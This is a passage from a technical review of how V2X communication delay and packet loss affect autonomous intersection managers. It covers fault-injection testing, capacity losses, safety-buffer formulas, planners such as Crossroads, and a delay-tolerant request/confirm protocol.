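A collision during a bad-link test may not be caused by the link. To check, Wu and colleagues simulate a second copy of the tested car that has perfect information and cannot affect the surrounding traffic. They attribute a failure to the link only if the car relying on messages fails and its copy stays safe. In 60 of 112 simulated scenes, the car made at least one decision while its information was wrong, but the link caused a failure in only one of those scenes.

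A test can also miss a real weakness if the fault comes at a harmless moment. Of 50 scenarios that Wu and colleagues designed around communication faults, only 7 caused a failure at first. In most of the others, the application detected or tolerated the missing or old messages. An automated search then varied the timing and strength of the faults and the vehicles' speeds and distances. A language model also rewrote some of the scenarios, and the number of failures rose to 32. The search ran in a simplified simulator, so some of those failures might not occur in the full one, but surviving a few arbitrary faults is still weak evidence that a planner is safe.

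Wu and colleagues also calculate how strong a fault has to be. If the software stops trusting information older than *B* seconds, the number of consecutive messages to drop is

(*B* − *L*) / *T*, rounded up

where *T* is the time between messages and *L* the latency. Their limit for warnings about crossing traffic is half a second. At ten messages a second and a latency of 20 milliseconds, that means dropping five messages in a row. A shorter burst may never trigger the software's response to old data, so the tester learns nothing about whether that response works.

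### What delay alone costs

The largest study of delay is *Assessing the impact of communication delays for Autonomous Intersection Management systems*, by Wang, Wen and Chao (2024). They ran over two million simulations in SUMO, covering four intersection-management systems at two multi-lane layouts, an ordinary four-way intersection and a roundabout. They delayed the messages between vehicles and manager, measured the effect on capacity and on the vehicles' travel delay, and fitted curves to the results.

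Both measures worsened linearly with latency up to 100 milliseconds. Capacity fell by 0.7–1.0% at 10 milliseconds and by 7–10% at 100 milliseconds, or about one percentage point for every 10 to 14 milliseconds. An intersection that could handle 2,000 vehicles an hour on a perfect link would handle 140 to 200 fewer at 100 milliseconds, and 28 to 40 fewer at 20 milliseconds, which is close to the average round trip at the Tongji test site.

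Wang and colleagues also found that the delay must stay below 247 milliseconds for the systems to outperform traffic lights. The straight-line relationship between delay and capacity holds only up to 100 milliseconds, so it can't be used to estimate how much capacity is left at 247. The 247-millisecond limit also depends on the type of traffic light in the comparison. A light that adapts to traffic usually performs better than one with fixed timing, so it would probably outperform the systems at a shorter delay. Designers can treat a delay of about a quarter of a second as the point at which to check again whether a central planner is better than the local signal.

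These results measure lost time and provide little evidence about collisions. Designers can make a manager tolerate delay by having vehicles wait or by keeping more space between them, both of which reduce capacity. In a planner without such protection, the same delay might cause crashes while leaving capacity intact. The results also cover delay but not packet loss. A planner that performs well with a steady 20-millisecond delay may still mishandle a single very late reply, such as the slowest one at the Tongji site.

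### Five algorithms on a noisy link

Ormándi's doctoral thesis, *Development and investigation of V2X communication-based control using Mixed-reality methods* (2025), compared five ways of running an intersection. The simulations joined SUMO to OMNeT++ and modelled the radio link in detail, from signal propagation and interference to the packing and unpacking of messages.

The first-come-first-served rule in this comparison lets only the nearest vehicle enter, so it is much more restrictive than Dresner and Stone's scheme, which lets several cars cross at once. The grid-based algorithm is closer to theirs because it reserves a path for each vehicle. The virtual traffic light sends ordinary red and green signals by radio. The tree-search planner tries many crossing orders and adjusts the vehicles' speeds to suit the best one it finds. In the fifth algorithm, which has no central planner, each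 vehicle uses the position broadcasts it receives to give way to traffic from the right.

Ormándi ran each algorithm in high and low traffic, with no added radio noise and with two levels of it. The noise affected both how many messages arrived and when. The table gives the average vehicle speed in metres per second.

| Algorithm | High traffic: no added noise | Noise | Strong noise | Low traffic: no added noise | Noise | Strong noise |
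|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 1.71 | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| Priority to the right | 2.98 | 3.15 | 3.17 | 12.12 | 12.26 | 12.27 |
| Virtual traffic light | 1.51 | 1.49 | 1.49 | 2.19 | 2.05 | 2.04 |
| Tree search | 5.44 | 6.42 | 6.18 | 8.92 | 8.81 | 11.06 |
| Grid-based | 2.13 | 2.64 | 2.14 | 2.02 | 2.35 | 1.55 |

In high traffic, strong noise cut the speed under first come, first served by 74%, probably because the rule admits one vehicle at a time and the intersection stays empty whenever that vehicle misses the message giving it permission. Speed under the virtual traffic light hardly changed, perhaps because one green signal serves a whole stream of cars and a car that misses one message can act on the next.

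The tree-search planner got 14% faster in high traffic and 24% faster in low traffic under strong noise. The grid-based algorithm sped up under moderate noise but slowed down again under strong noise.

With no added noise, first come, first served was unexpectedly slower in low traffic than in high traffic. The thesis reports that occupancy under this rule, the share of the road that vehicles cover, was 59% in low traffic and 58% in high traffic. Both traffic levels probably exceeded what the rule could handle, so its low-traffic results do not describe a quiet intersection.

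Ormándi also reports an increase in average speed of up to 122%, but the largest increase in the table is 67%, for first come, first served in low traffic with moderate noise. Ormándi concludes that simpler algorithms are more robust. The virtual traffic light and priority to the right fit that conclusion, but first come, first served is just as simple and had the largest fall.

### Why traffic can speed up as the link gets worse

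Higher average speed on a worse link can mean that vehicles have stopped giving way. Suppose two cars approach on crossing roads at 50 km/h and would arrive together. A planner that receives reports from both slows one to 30 km/h, so their average speed is 40 km/h. If the reports from the car it would have slowed are lost, and that car keeps its speed when it receives no instructions, both cars reach the crossing at 50 km/h and collide. Their average speed is then 25% higher than when the planner slowed one of them.

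BME Traffic Lab's *The importance of V2X simulation*, a 2023 summary of the research behind Ormándi's comparison, describes both effects. Some algorithms improved as the link got worse, up to a threshold, and some behaved unsafely when large losses and delays left them missing information. The summary does not attribute the rise in speed to missing vehicles, so this explanation is an inference.

There are also harmless explanations. A planner may slow cars more than it needs to on a perfect link, so receiving fewer messages makes it less cautious without making it unsafe. BME Traffic Lab seems to favour this view, since it takes the improvement as a sign that an algorithm needs further optimisation. A tree search with fewer known vehicles also has fewer orders to try, so it may find a good one sooner. Average speed cannot distinguish these cases from the dangerous one. Collision counts and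 the smallest gaps between vehicles could. Ormándi's thesis reports a significant rise in accident risk but gives neither of these measures.

*A Robust Cooperative Vehicle Coordination Framework for Intersection Crossing* measures both collisions and travel time. It simulates 20 vehicles that report to a central manager over a limited number of radio channels. With 20 channels, every vehicle can report every 0.1 seconds. With five, each vehicle reports about every 0.4 seconds on average, and the manager predicts its position between reports. The table compares the framework's planner with an earlier one that reserves space and replans as errors build up.

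| Channels | Framework's planner: runs with a collision | Time for all 20 to pass | Earlier planner: runs with a collision | Time for all 20 to pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5.0% | 18.9 s | 7.0% | 32.2 s |
| 15 | 5.6% | 19.3 s | 8.0% | 33.0 s |
| 10 | 7.0% | 19.9 s | 10.2% | 34.0 s |
| 5 | 9.4% | 20.9 s | 13.8% | 35.2 s |

Cutting the channels from 20 to 5 nearly doubled the collisions under both planners but lengthened the passing time by only about 10%. An operator who monitored only travel time would have noticed the slight slowdown but not the rise in collisions. The collision rates do not predict those at a real junction, because vehicles arrived at 1.2 per second in each lane, or 4,320 an hour, about twice what a real lane can carry. The comparison between channel numbers is more useful. With 500 runs per setting, the rise from 25 collisions to 47 is unlikely to be due to chance.

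Smaller differences in the same study are less reliable. When the chance that a report gets through varied between 0.905 and 0.995 instead of staying at 0.95, the collision rate rose from 7.0% to 7.2%, which is one more run out of 500. The study also gives collision rates of 6.8% when 90% of reports arrive and 7.4% when all of them do, contrary to its conclusion that more losses cause more collisions. The two figures were probably swapped, but they differ by only three runs. Differences are even harder to detect when collisions are rarer. An 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.4% to 0.8% of runs requires nearly 6,000 runs at each setting.

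A small error in a planned path does not show that a system is safe either. *OmniV2X* (2026) describes a learned planner for a single car that also uses messages from roadside equipment. With 500 milliseconds of added latency, its planned path was on average 0.853 metres from the reference path, only slightly worse than without the added latency. That is encouraging for a vehicle with its own sensors. An error of that size may not matter on an empty road, but it could cause a collision between two cars that a central planner has scheduled to pass closely. An average also hides the few cases where the path was far off.

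### What simulations leave out

A simulated test is only as reliable as its radio model. In the simulation by Wu and colleagues, signals lose strength for every metre of building they pass through. Reducing that loss from 5 to 1 decibel per metre raised the share of one virtual town's roads within radio range from 47.7% to 95.8%. Raising or lowering the transmitter's power by 10 decibels changed that share by less than four percentage points. One assumption about buildings can therefore determine whether a planner appears to have a good link or a bad one. A planner would also perform very differently under the two sidelink models that Bello and colleagues compared. A designer should test the planner with both a pessimistic and an optimistic model, then narrow the range with measurements from the site.

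*Performance Evaluation of V2X Communication Using Large-Scale Traffic Data* observes that most evaluations use artificial traffic, which may lack features of real traffic, and uses vehicle movements recorded by drones instead. Recorded movements show more accurately how busy the channel gets, but they are less suitable for testing a planner because a recorded car cannot slow down in response to the planner's commands.

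Detailed radio simulation is also slow, which limits the number of runs and rules out tests with a real car in the loop. Ormándi cut the time per simulation step by about 96% by simulating nearby vehicles individually and using a single transmitter to represent all the more distant ones. The number of lost packets stayed within 10% of the detailed simulation. But the total can be close even when the losses fall on the wrong vehicles or come in unrealistic bursts, and those details matter most for planning.

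Testing with real radios avoids part of the modelling problem. BME Traffic Lab's *mixed reality v2x testing with sdr interference* (2025) describes tests on the Hungarian M5 motorway in which a programmable radio transmitted noise to disrupt V2X equipment in moving cars. The noise caused the loss of up to 29.69% of messages and sometimes blocked communication completely. According to Ormándi's thesis, the campaign lasted 70 minutes and used three vehicles on a route of about 10 kilometres. The researchers were testing the interference system rather than an intersection planner, but the same equipment would let a designer put a few real cars among simulated ones, interrupt their messages at a chosen moment, and measure the effect of delays in real radios, software and brakes.

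## Calculating safety margins and planning with late information

A planner can keep vehicles apart even when reports are late or missing if it leaves enough room for what each vehicle may have done since its last report. Too little room causes collisions, and too much wastes road space. The room needed depends on how old the information is and how well the planner can predict what each vehicle has done since then.

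### From information age to distance

At ten messages a second, with 50 milliseconds of latency and two losses in a row, the age of the information peaks at 3 × 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.35 seconds. A car at 15 m/s (54 km/h) travels 5.25 metres in that time, which is more than the length of most cars. A planner that treats the last reported position as current therefore needs a buffer of at least 5.25 metres.

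A planner that projects the car forward at its reported speed places it 5.25 metres further along, and is wrong only if the car has changed speed. If it began braking at 4 m/s² just after taking the measurement, the error is

½ × 4 × 0.35² = 0.245 metres

or about a twentieth of the original 5.25. The buffer now depends on how sharply a car can change speed, and no longer on how fast it is going.

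The remaining error grows with the square of the information age, so long bursts of loss cost far more than short ones.

| Losses in a row | Information age | Distance travelled at 15 m/s | Prediction error, braking at 4 m/s² | Prediction error, braking at 8 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.15 s | 2.25 m | 0.05 m | 0.09 m |
| 2 | 0.35 s | 5.25 m | 0.25 m | 0.49 m |
| 5 | 0.65 s | 9.75 m | 0.85 m | 1.69 m |
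| 10 | 1.15 s | 17.25 m | 2.65 m | 5.29 m |

The buffer has to extend both in front of the car and behind it, because the predicted position can be too far forward or too far back. A braking car may still be in the intersection after its predicted exit time, and an accelerating car arrives early.

A full calculation also includes errors in the report itself. If the reported position is wrong by up to *p* metres and the speed by up to *q* m/s, the buffer on each side has to be at least

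*p* + *qA* + ½*aA*²

where *A* is the information age and *a* the hardest likely braking or acceleration. The planner should also add its computing time and the downlink latency to *A*, because the car keeps moving until the command takes effect. In the Modena tests, satellite positions were several metres out, so *p* alone would be much larger than the other two terms, and a faster radio would hardly reduce the buffer.

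Prediction also relies on timestamps. If the car's clock and the planner's differ by 10 milliseconds, the predicted position of a car at 15 m/s is off by another 0.15 metres.

### A controller that allows for every possible position

*Latency-Robust Control of High-Speed Signal-Free Intersections* (Liu, Nicolai-Scanio and colleagues, 2020) describes a central planner with this kind of calculation built in. A roadside unit sends each vehicle a target speed at regular time steps. Because vehicles do not follow their targets exactly, the planner works with the full range of positions each could occupy.

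Suppose a car reports position *x* and speed *s*. The report takes θ seconds to arrive, and the new command takes another θ seconds to reach the car. For the first θ seconds the planner assumes the reported speed. For the second, it assumes that the car's speed is within ε of its previous target, *u*. When the command arrives, the car is therefore somewhere between

*x* + θ(*s* + *u* − ε) and *x* + θ(*s* + *u* + ε)

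This range is 2θε metres long. The car then follows the new command for one time step of δ seconds, again to within ε, which adds 2δε metres. At the end of the step, the range is 2ε(θ + δ) metres long.

To keep two cars apart, the planner compares the rearmost possible position of the car in front with the foremost possible position of the car behind. The distance between these positions must be at least the rear car's speed multiplied by a minimum time gap. The planner applies the same rule to cars on crossing roads, using their distances from the intersection and a longer time gap. Working from front to back, it gives each car the highest target speed the car can reach within the step without breaking the rule.

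A safe command exists only if the rear car could keep its distance by braking as hard as it can. A car that enters the control zone too fast or too close to the car in front may have no safe command, so the safety guarantee depends on the speed and spacing of vehicles as they enter.

Liu and colleagues also derived a lower bound on capacity:

*F* ≥ *v* / (2ε(θ + δ) + *hv*)

Here *F* is the number of vehicles that can cross per second, *v* the top speed in m/s, and *h* the minimum time gap in seconds between vehicles from different directions. As before, ε is the speed error in m/s, θ the latency in each direction and δ the time step. The formula follows from the time each vehicle takes up at the crossing point, which is the 2ε(θ + δ)/*v* seconds its range of possible positions needs to pass, plus the gap *h*. The bound assumes vehicles from the two roads alternate, which is the worst order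 because crossing vehicles need the larger gap.

With *v* = 15 m/s, *h* = 1.5 s, δ = 0.5 s, ε = 2 m/s and no latency, the bound is 0.612 vehicles per second, or about 2,204 an hour. A latency of 0.1 seconds lowers it by 1.6%, to 0.602, or 2,169 an hour. The time step has a larger effect than the latency. If every car followed its target speed exactly, the bound would be 0.667, so the half-second step alone lowers it by 8%.

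In the simulations by Wang, Wen and Chao, 100 milliseconds of latency reduced capacity by 7–10%. Part of the difference probably comes from prediction. The formula multiplies latency by twice the speed error, here 4 m/s, but a planner that does not predict has to allow for the full speed of 15 m/s. That would add 1.5 metres per vehicle if the latency counts in one direction, reducing capacity by 5.8%, or 3 metres if it counts in both, reducing capacity by 10.9%. These figures are close to the simulated losses, although that may be a coincidence.

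The large time gap also makes the loss from latency look smaller, because *hv* accounts for 22.5 of the 24.9 metres in the denominator. With a gap of 0.5 seconds instead of 1.5, the same latency would lower the bound by 4%. The planners with the largest claimed improvements over traffic lights use the smallest gaps, so latency would lower their bounds the most. The formula also describes a steady stream at top speed, whereas simulated vehicles may have to slow down, wait or send another request when a reply comes late.

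The model leaves out packet loss. The planner can detect a missing report and could widen the range by 2εδ, or 2 metres in the example. Allowing for one missing report from every vehicle would lower the bound to 0.558. Lost commands are worse because the car can then be outside its calculated range, where the safety condition no longer protects it. For example, a car that misses a series of commands to slow from 15 to 10 m/s ends up 5 m/s above its target, but the planner has allowed for an error of only 2 m/s.

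The derivation also assumes that the latency θ is known and much shorter than the time step. A designer can substitute a worst-case value for θ, but that value must also be much shorter than the step. At 0.5 seconds the formula still gives 0.566 vehicles per second, but the derivation no longer holds because the latency is as long as the step.

The safety proof also does not cover the traffic described by the capacity formula, in which all cars travel at the same speed. Having a safe command now does not guarantee one at the next step, so Liu and colleagues add a condition for all later steps. At constant speeds, it requires each car to be slower than the one in front by at least (*a*δ + ε)/2, where *a* is the maximum acceleration. With *a* = 4 m/s² and the values above, that is 2 m/s. Traffic moving at a single speed may well be safe, because the condition is stricter than necessary, but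 Liu and colleagues did not simulate the controller, so there are no test results to confirm this.

### Attaching a time to each command

Latency on a real link varies from one message to the next, so a planner cannot predict exactly when a car will act on a command. *Crossroads* (Andert, 2017) solves this problem by including an execution time in each command.

The method improves on planners that send a target speed for the car to adopt as soon as it arrives. Those planners need a buffer equal to the top speed multiplied by the longest possible round-trip time. Andert measured the delay with one-tenth-scale cars. Computing took up to 135 milliseconds when four cars arrived together, and the radio took up to 15 milliseconds. At 3 m/s, this 150-millisecond total required 0.45 metres of extra buffer for a car 0.57 metres long. Sensor, control and clock errors together required less than 0.08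 metres at each end.

In Crossroads, the car puts a timestamp on its request. The manager adds a delay bound, which is the longest latency, retransmissions included, that a design assumes can occur. Here the bound covers the whole round trip, including computing. The sum is the execution time, and the car keeps its current speed until then. The manager can therefore calculate where the car will be when it starts to respond:

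position at request + speed at request × delay bound

Replies that take 20 and 140 milliseconds now produce the same movement, so the buffer no longer has to cover the difference. The clocks must agree, and in Andert's tests they did to within a millisecond. If no reply comes in time, the car sends another request and, if necessary, stops before the intersection.

Andert compared Crossroads with a planner that used the larger buffer. In ten traffic scenarios with the scale cars, the average wait under the larger buffer was 1.24 times as long as under Crossroads in the heaviest traffic and 1.08 times as long in the lightest. In computer simulations with 160 cars, Crossroads had 1.36 times the throughput of the larger-buffer planner on average and up to 1.62 times. It also averaged 1.15 times the throughput of Dresner and Stone's reservation scheme. These figures come from the results chapter;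 the abstract gives 1.62 and 1.36 as the averages. Skysong's figure of 1.62 appears to be the same result, but Andert obtained it in simulation, not with the scale cars.

The word "throughput" is also misleading here, because Andert divides the number of cars by their total waiting time. A ratio of 1.36 means that waits were about 26% shorter, not that 36% more cars crossed per hour.

*Safe and Robust Cooperative Algorithm for Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (Khayatian, 2021) develops the method into Crossroads+, which also allows for the time a car takes to change speed. In one example, a car slowing to a target of 1 m/s would reach the conflict point early because it cannot slow down instantly, so the manager sends 0.84 m/s instead. For each new car, the manager calculates a safe speed with respect to every car whose path crosses the new car's path, and sends the lowest of these speeds.

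The time gap between two cars at a crossing point is

(longest car + sensor buffer) / lowest speed the manager assigns

For a 6-metre car, a 1-metre sensor buffer and a minimum speed of 5 m/s, the gap is 1.4 seconds. Khayatian's proof that this gap prevents collisions does not fully allow for the width of the cars. If two cars of the maximum length cross at the minimum speed, their corners can overlap when the buffer is shorter than a car's width. Adding the width of a car to the numerator fixes this, and raises the gap in the example to 1.8 seconds for 2-metre-wide cars.

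Khayatian tested Crossroads+ with eight scale cars on a slower system, where the round trip took up to 1.8 seconds. At 3.5 m/s, the conventional planner needed a 6.3-metre buffer, more than ten car lengths. Crossroads+ improved throughput by 15% on average, again measured by waiting time. In a simulation of full-size cars at 22.3 m/s (80 km/h), the assumed round trip was 1.1 seconds, mostly computing time, and the conventional planner needed a 24.5-metre buffer. Crossroads+ did 36% better than the conventional planner and 16% better than a reservation scheme.

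The simulation put both competing schemes at a disadvantage. The planner with the large buffer could handle at most 0.02 cars per second in each lane, or 72 an hour, which is very light traffic. Khayatian also gave the reservation scheme the extra buffer, although Andert argues that it doesn't need one because its cars propose their own arrival times. The 16% advantage is therefore probably too high. The reservation scheme did need up to 14 times as many messages, because rejected cars kept sending new requests.

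Crossroads allows for delay on the approach road instead of at the intersection. With a delay bound of 1.1 seconds, a car at 22.3 m/s travels 24.5 metres before it responds, but it does so far enough from the intersection that the distance matters less. In Khayatian's simulations, shortening the delay bound improved travel times only slightly, while moving the request point from 100 to 125 metres away reduced waiting. A designer can therefore choose a generous bound. At the Tongji test site, a bound of 0.7 seconds would have covered the longest round trip in good coverage, excluding computing time, and a car at 15 m/s would hold its speed for 10.5 metres.

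A car given a fixed target speed still cannot make up time lost to a gust of wind or a bump. In Khayatian's later design, Robust Intersection Management (RIM), the manager sends an arrival time and an arrival speed instead. The car plans its own approach to meet them and corrects deviations along the way, so the manager needs no extra buffer for such disturbances.

### Predicting vehicles between messages

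Specifying an execution time does not help when the planner or another car stops receiving position reports. The software can assume that the missing vehicle keeps a constant speed for a fraction of a second, but if that vehicle brakes at 4 m/s², its predicted position will be wrong by 8 metres after two seconds. Predictions can stay accurate for longer if the software also has the rule that the vehicle uses to choose its speed.

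*Motion Estimation of Connected and Automated Vehicles under Communication Delay* describes such a method. It places cars from all roads in one imaginary lane, ordered by their distance from the intersection, and each car follows the one ahead. A car's acceleration depends on the gap to the car it follows and the difference in their speeds, so the software can predict the motion of the whole line. It assumes that the leader accelerates towards a preset speed, then works out how each following car will respond in turn. If a car's messages stop, the car following it uses the latest predicted path in place of live data.

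The test ran in a game engine on a model of four intersections in San Francisco. One car's messages had an average delay of 40 milliseconds, based on earlier 4G measurements, and some were lost at random. Two long losses, like those a building might cause, also occurred between the fourth and eighth seconds. The position error was below 0.2 metres with a prediction step of 0.01 seconds but reached 5.8 metres with a step of one second.

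Frequent prediction takes more computing. The simulation's lowest frame rate was 19 frames per second with the one-second step and 6 with the shortest. One computer simulated all the cars, so the load on each real car would be smaller. A central planner that predicts every vehicle would have the same problem, though.

The study does not measure throughput, but Liu and colleagues' formula gives a rough idea of how much position uncertainty reduces it. With the same speed and time gap as before and no position uncertainty, the bound is 0.667 vehicles per second. An error of 0.2 metres in either direction lowers the bound by less than 2%, and an error of 5.8 metres lowers it by about a third.

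The small errors also depend on the simulated cars obeying the rule that the software uses to predict them. A real car may brake for a pedestrian, which the rule would not predict. The buffer should therefore still cover the hardest braking possible during a gap in messages, even if the usual prediction error is a few centimetres. During the long losses, one simulated car got somewhat too close to the car with the poor link. They were on different roads, so there was no risk of a rear-end collision, but the danger at an intersection comes mainly from crossing traffic.

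### Giving radio capacity to the vehicles that need it

Sending more reports reduces information age but fills the channel, which can cause more packet loss. In *Collision-Aware Communication for Intersection Management of Automated Vehicles*, Steinmetz, Hult and colleagues (2018) looked for the smallest number of reports that would keep vehicles safe. Two cars far from the intersection can go a long time without reporting, because either could still brake if the prediction were wrong.

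After each report, the manager calculates the range of positions and speeds that a car could have at every future step. It also calculates the combinations of positions and speeds from which two cars could no longer avoid each other. This only requires checking two extreme cases, in which one car brakes as hard as possible while the other accelerates as hard as possible. The manager then schedules the next report for the last step before the cars could reach one of these combinations. As the cars get closer to the intersection, smaller errors become dangerous and the reports become more frequent.

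Steinmetz and colleagues simulated two cars that started 150 metres from the intersection at 70 km/h and would have collided if neither changed speed. The second car was to enter the intersection 0.02 to 0.04 seconds after the first left. They ran the simulation 10,000 times for each reporting schedule. The control cost in the table combines deviations from 70 km/h with the strength of braking and acceleration, so a lower value means a smoother crossing.

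| Reporting schedule | Average number of reports | Collisions in 10,000 runs | Control cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 0.1 s | 85.9 | 0 | 3,018 |
| Every 1 s | 9.0 | 155 | 1,878 |
| Only when a collision becomes possible | 8.9 | 0 | 3,975 |
| The same, but at least once a second | 12.9 | 0 | 3,241 |

The second and third schedules used almost the same number of reports, but only the evenly spaced one caused collisions. After the initial report, the collision-aware schedule usually waited nearly five seconds before the next and sent most of its reports during the final approach. It used 90% fewer reports than the first schedule, but its control cost was 32% higher because the manager corrected errors later and more sharply. Requiring a report at least once a second cut the increase to 7%.

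The experiment used only two cars, so it could not measure throughput. The reduction in messages would probably be smaller at a busy intersection, where many pairs of cars are close to a possible collision at once.

The method also assumes that every report arrives and that delays are negligible. This assumption matters more here than for a planner that receives ten reports a second, because each report comes at the last safe moment. If 10% of reports went missing independently, a car that sent nine reports would lose at least one in about 60% of crossings. A designer could schedule each report several steps early to leave time for repeats, but a burst of losses might remove the repeats too. Steinmetz and colleagues leave delay and packet loss to future work.

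### Planning with probabilities

*A Robust Cooperative Vehicle Coordination Framework for Intersection Crossing* combines prediction with selective reporting and accounts for packet loss. Its planner represents each car's position as a bell-shaped probability distribution around the expected position, which spreads out while reports are missing and narrows when one arrives. The planner allows a small, chosen probability that two cars come too close, whereas Liu and colleagues' planner gives equal weight to every position within a fixed range.

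For each pair of cars, the planner requires

*D* − *d* ≥ *z*σ

where *D* is the distance between their expected positions, *d* the minimum safe distance (4 metres in the simulations), and σ the combined standard deviation of the two positions along the line between them. The factor *z* depends on the accepted probability. It is 1.28 for one in ten, 3.09 for one in a thousand and 3.72 for one in ten thousand. If each car's position has a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, σ is about 0.71 metres and the extra distances are 0.9, 2.2 and 2.6 metres. A much stricter limit therefore needs only moderately more room, provided that the errors really follow a bell curve. A car that has missed a command may be much further away than the curve predicts.

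The planner also reduces the spread by calculating, along with each planned movement, how strongly the car should correct itself if it drifts from the plan. It plans two seconds ahead, carries out the first tenth of a second and then plans again. In a test with four left-turning cars, it had 4 collisions in 100 runs, compared with 14 for a standard probabilistic planner with a fixed correction strength.

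When there are too few radio channels for every car to report, a scheduler decides which cars may do so. It favours cars whose positions are uncertain, gives ten times the weight to cars inside the intersection, and gives lower priority to cars that have reported often. With 10 channels, this led to about 25% fewer collisions than giving priority to the cars whose information was oldest. With 20 cars, adding channels beyond 12 brought almost no further improvement.

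The next table shows the share of runs that ended in a collision and the time all the cars took to pass when there were enough channels for every car. The reservation planner takes the cars one at a time and searches for free blocks of road space and time for each.

| Cars | Framework's planner | Standard probabilistic planner | Reservation planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.4%, 7.1 s | 1.0%, 7.3 s | 0.6%, 8.5 s |
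| 10 | 1.6%, 10.4 s | 3.0%, 11.1 s | 2.4%, 13.2 s |
| 15 | 3.0%, 14.3 s | 5.6%, 15.7 s | 4.6%, 19.7 s |
| 20 | 5.0%, 18.9 s | 11.0%, 21.1 s | 9.0%, 27.1 s |

The framework's planner was safer and faster than the other two. Much of the time saved over the reservation planner comes from planning all the cars together. The computing this requires grows roughly with the cube of the number of cars, so doubling the traffic could multiply it by eight. The simulation does not include latency, so a designer would have to add the computing and radio delays to the prediction, as Liu and colleagues do.

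The collision rates are high partly because the planner accepted a probability of one in ten for each pair. Another 500 runs per setting used stricter limits and coordinated cars in batches of two. With 20 cars, there were 4 collisions at a limit of one in a hundred, 2 at one in a thousand and 3 at one in ten thousand. The study recommends one in a thousand because a stricter limit can leave the planner with no workable plan. That explanation is plausible, but a difference of one collision in 500 runs is too small to support it.

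Even the strictest limit does not make a whole run safe, because it applies separately to each pair of cars at each step. Twenty cars form 190 pairs, so ten steps a second give 1,900 chances of a collision every second. If each has a probability of one in ten thousand, the guarantee allows a collision probability of up to 19% per second. The simulated rate was far lower, but 3 collisions among 10,000 cars would still be unacceptable on a real road. The study gives no passing times for the stricter limits, so it does not show how much of the planner's speed would remain at a safer setting.

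## Designing a message exchange that tolerates delay and loss

Safety buffers, and execution times like those in Crossroads, deal with messages that arrive late. They do not help when a car never receives a permission that the manager has sent, which leaves the car and the manager with different plans. To handle such losses, the message exchange must specify what each message permits, when the permission ends, and what a car does when no message comes.

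In *Design and Analysis of Delay-Tolerant Intelligent Intersection Management* (2019), Zheng, Lin and colleagues built a message exchange that tolerates delay and loss at intersections with several lanes in each direction. They proved that, under certain conditions, it is safe and every car eventually gets through.

### A permission that expires

The protocol has three messages:

- **Request**, from the car. It contains a number for this particular crossing, the car's present and intended roads, its estimated arrival time, and whether it is at the front of its lane.
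- **Confirm**, from the manager. It gives the car a time window in which to enter the intersection.
- **Cancel**, from the car. This optional message tells the manager that the car will not use a particular Confirm.

A car stops before the intersection unless it has a Confirm whose window is open. If it gets no answer, it sends its request again, as in Dresner and Stone's scheme. If a Confirm or Cancel is lost, the manager keeps the intersection reserved until the window ends. The manager uses roadside cameras or loop detectors to detect whether the car has entered or left, so it needs no message from the car.

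The car is always in one of four states.

| State | What the car does | When it changes state |
|---|---|---|
| Approaching, not confirmed | Keeps its speed and sends Requests at a fixed interval | A Confirm arrives, or the car gets close enough that it must start braking |
| Decelerating, not confirmed | Brakes to stop before the line and keeps sending Requests | A Confirm arrives |
| Approaching, confirmed | Keeps its speed and checks the window | It reaches the intersection in time, or finds that it cannot use the window and goes back to an unconfirmed state |
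| Entering | Drives through to its exit lane | It comes within range of the next intersection |

According to the description of the published algorithm, a confirmed car gives up its permission if it cannot arrive in time, but in the algorithm itself, the car does so only once its window has ended. In the simulations, cars drove at up to 10 m/s and braked at 4.5 m/s², so a car at top speed needed 11.1 metres to stop. If that car were 5 metres from the line when its window ended, it would run into the intersection. A car should therefore compare its predicted arrival with the end of its window while it still has room to stop.

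Only the car can cancel a permission to enter. *Timing and Security Analysis of VANET-based Intelligent Transportation Systems* (Zheng, Sayin and colleagues, 2017) explains why the manager must never do so. Suppose the manager confirms car A, then sends A a cancellation and confirms car B on a crossing route. If A receives the Confirm late and never receives the cancellation, both cars enter. A car that cancels its own permission will not enter even if its message is lost, so the loss only causes delay.

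A late Cancel can still be dangerous if the manager applies it to the wrong Confirm. A car might cancel one Confirm, ask again and receive a second before the manager gets the Cancel. If the manager then deleted the second Confirm from its records, it could admit crossing traffic while the car still had a valid window. The Cancel therefore contains the identification number of the Confirm it refers to, and the manager has to check that number. The car should ignore any further copy of a Confirm it has cancelled.

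### One window for a whole queue

At regular intervals, the manager picks the front car with the earliest estimated arrival and compares its route with those of all the cars on its confirmed list. If any route conflicts, it confirms no cars in that round. This leaves some road space unused, but it prevents a stream of later arrivals from keeping the first car waiting indefinitely. If there is no conflict, the manager confirms the car together with those queuing behind it for the same exit lane, then looks for front cars in other lanes that can go at the same time.

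Cars on crossing routes are never inside the intersection at the same time, so the protocol cannot interleave them as closely as Dresner and Stone's scheme does. Zheng and colleagues (2017) argue that finely timed crossings are too vulnerable to delay and that passengers may not accept them.

A manager could give the cars in a queue consecutive windows, such as 10–13, 13–16 and 16–19 seconds, but one missing Request can make the later windows useless. If seven cars are waiting and only the first car's Request is late, the other six receive permissions they cannot use because the first car blocks them. With three seconds each, the intersection would stand empty for 18 seconds.

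The 2019 protocol gives every car in the queue the same time window and lets the cars keep their own order using their sensors. It confirms a car only if the front car in that lane also has permission. A car that has not entered by the end of the window stops and sends another Request. Losing a Request from the middle of the queue can still waste time, because a car with permission may be stuck behind the car that sent it.

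*Delay-Aware Design, Analysis and Verification of Intelligent Intersection Management* (2017), by Zheng, Lin and colleagues, describes an earlier version for single-lane roads, which also discarded messages after a fixed lifetime. Discarding them creates gaps even when the link delivers every message. Suppose the lifetime is 1.5 seconds, the second car in a queue sends its Request at time 0, and the first and third send theirs at 1 second. If the manager is busy with other roads until 2 seconds, the second car's Request has expired by then, and the manager confirms only the first and third cars. The 2019 protocol keeps each Request until the manager answers it or the car sends a newer one.

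### Choosing when the window ends

The window starts when the manager sends the Confirm and ends at

max(*now*, *A*) + *D* + *ng*

where *A* is the front car's estimated arrival time, *D* the delay bound, *n* the number of cars in the queue and *g* the time one car takes to cross. If the front car will arrive at 10 seconds and three cars need 3 seconds each, a delay bound of 4.1 seconds ends the window at 10 + 4.1 + 9 = 23.1 seconds. A bound of 0.5 seconds ends it at 19.5.

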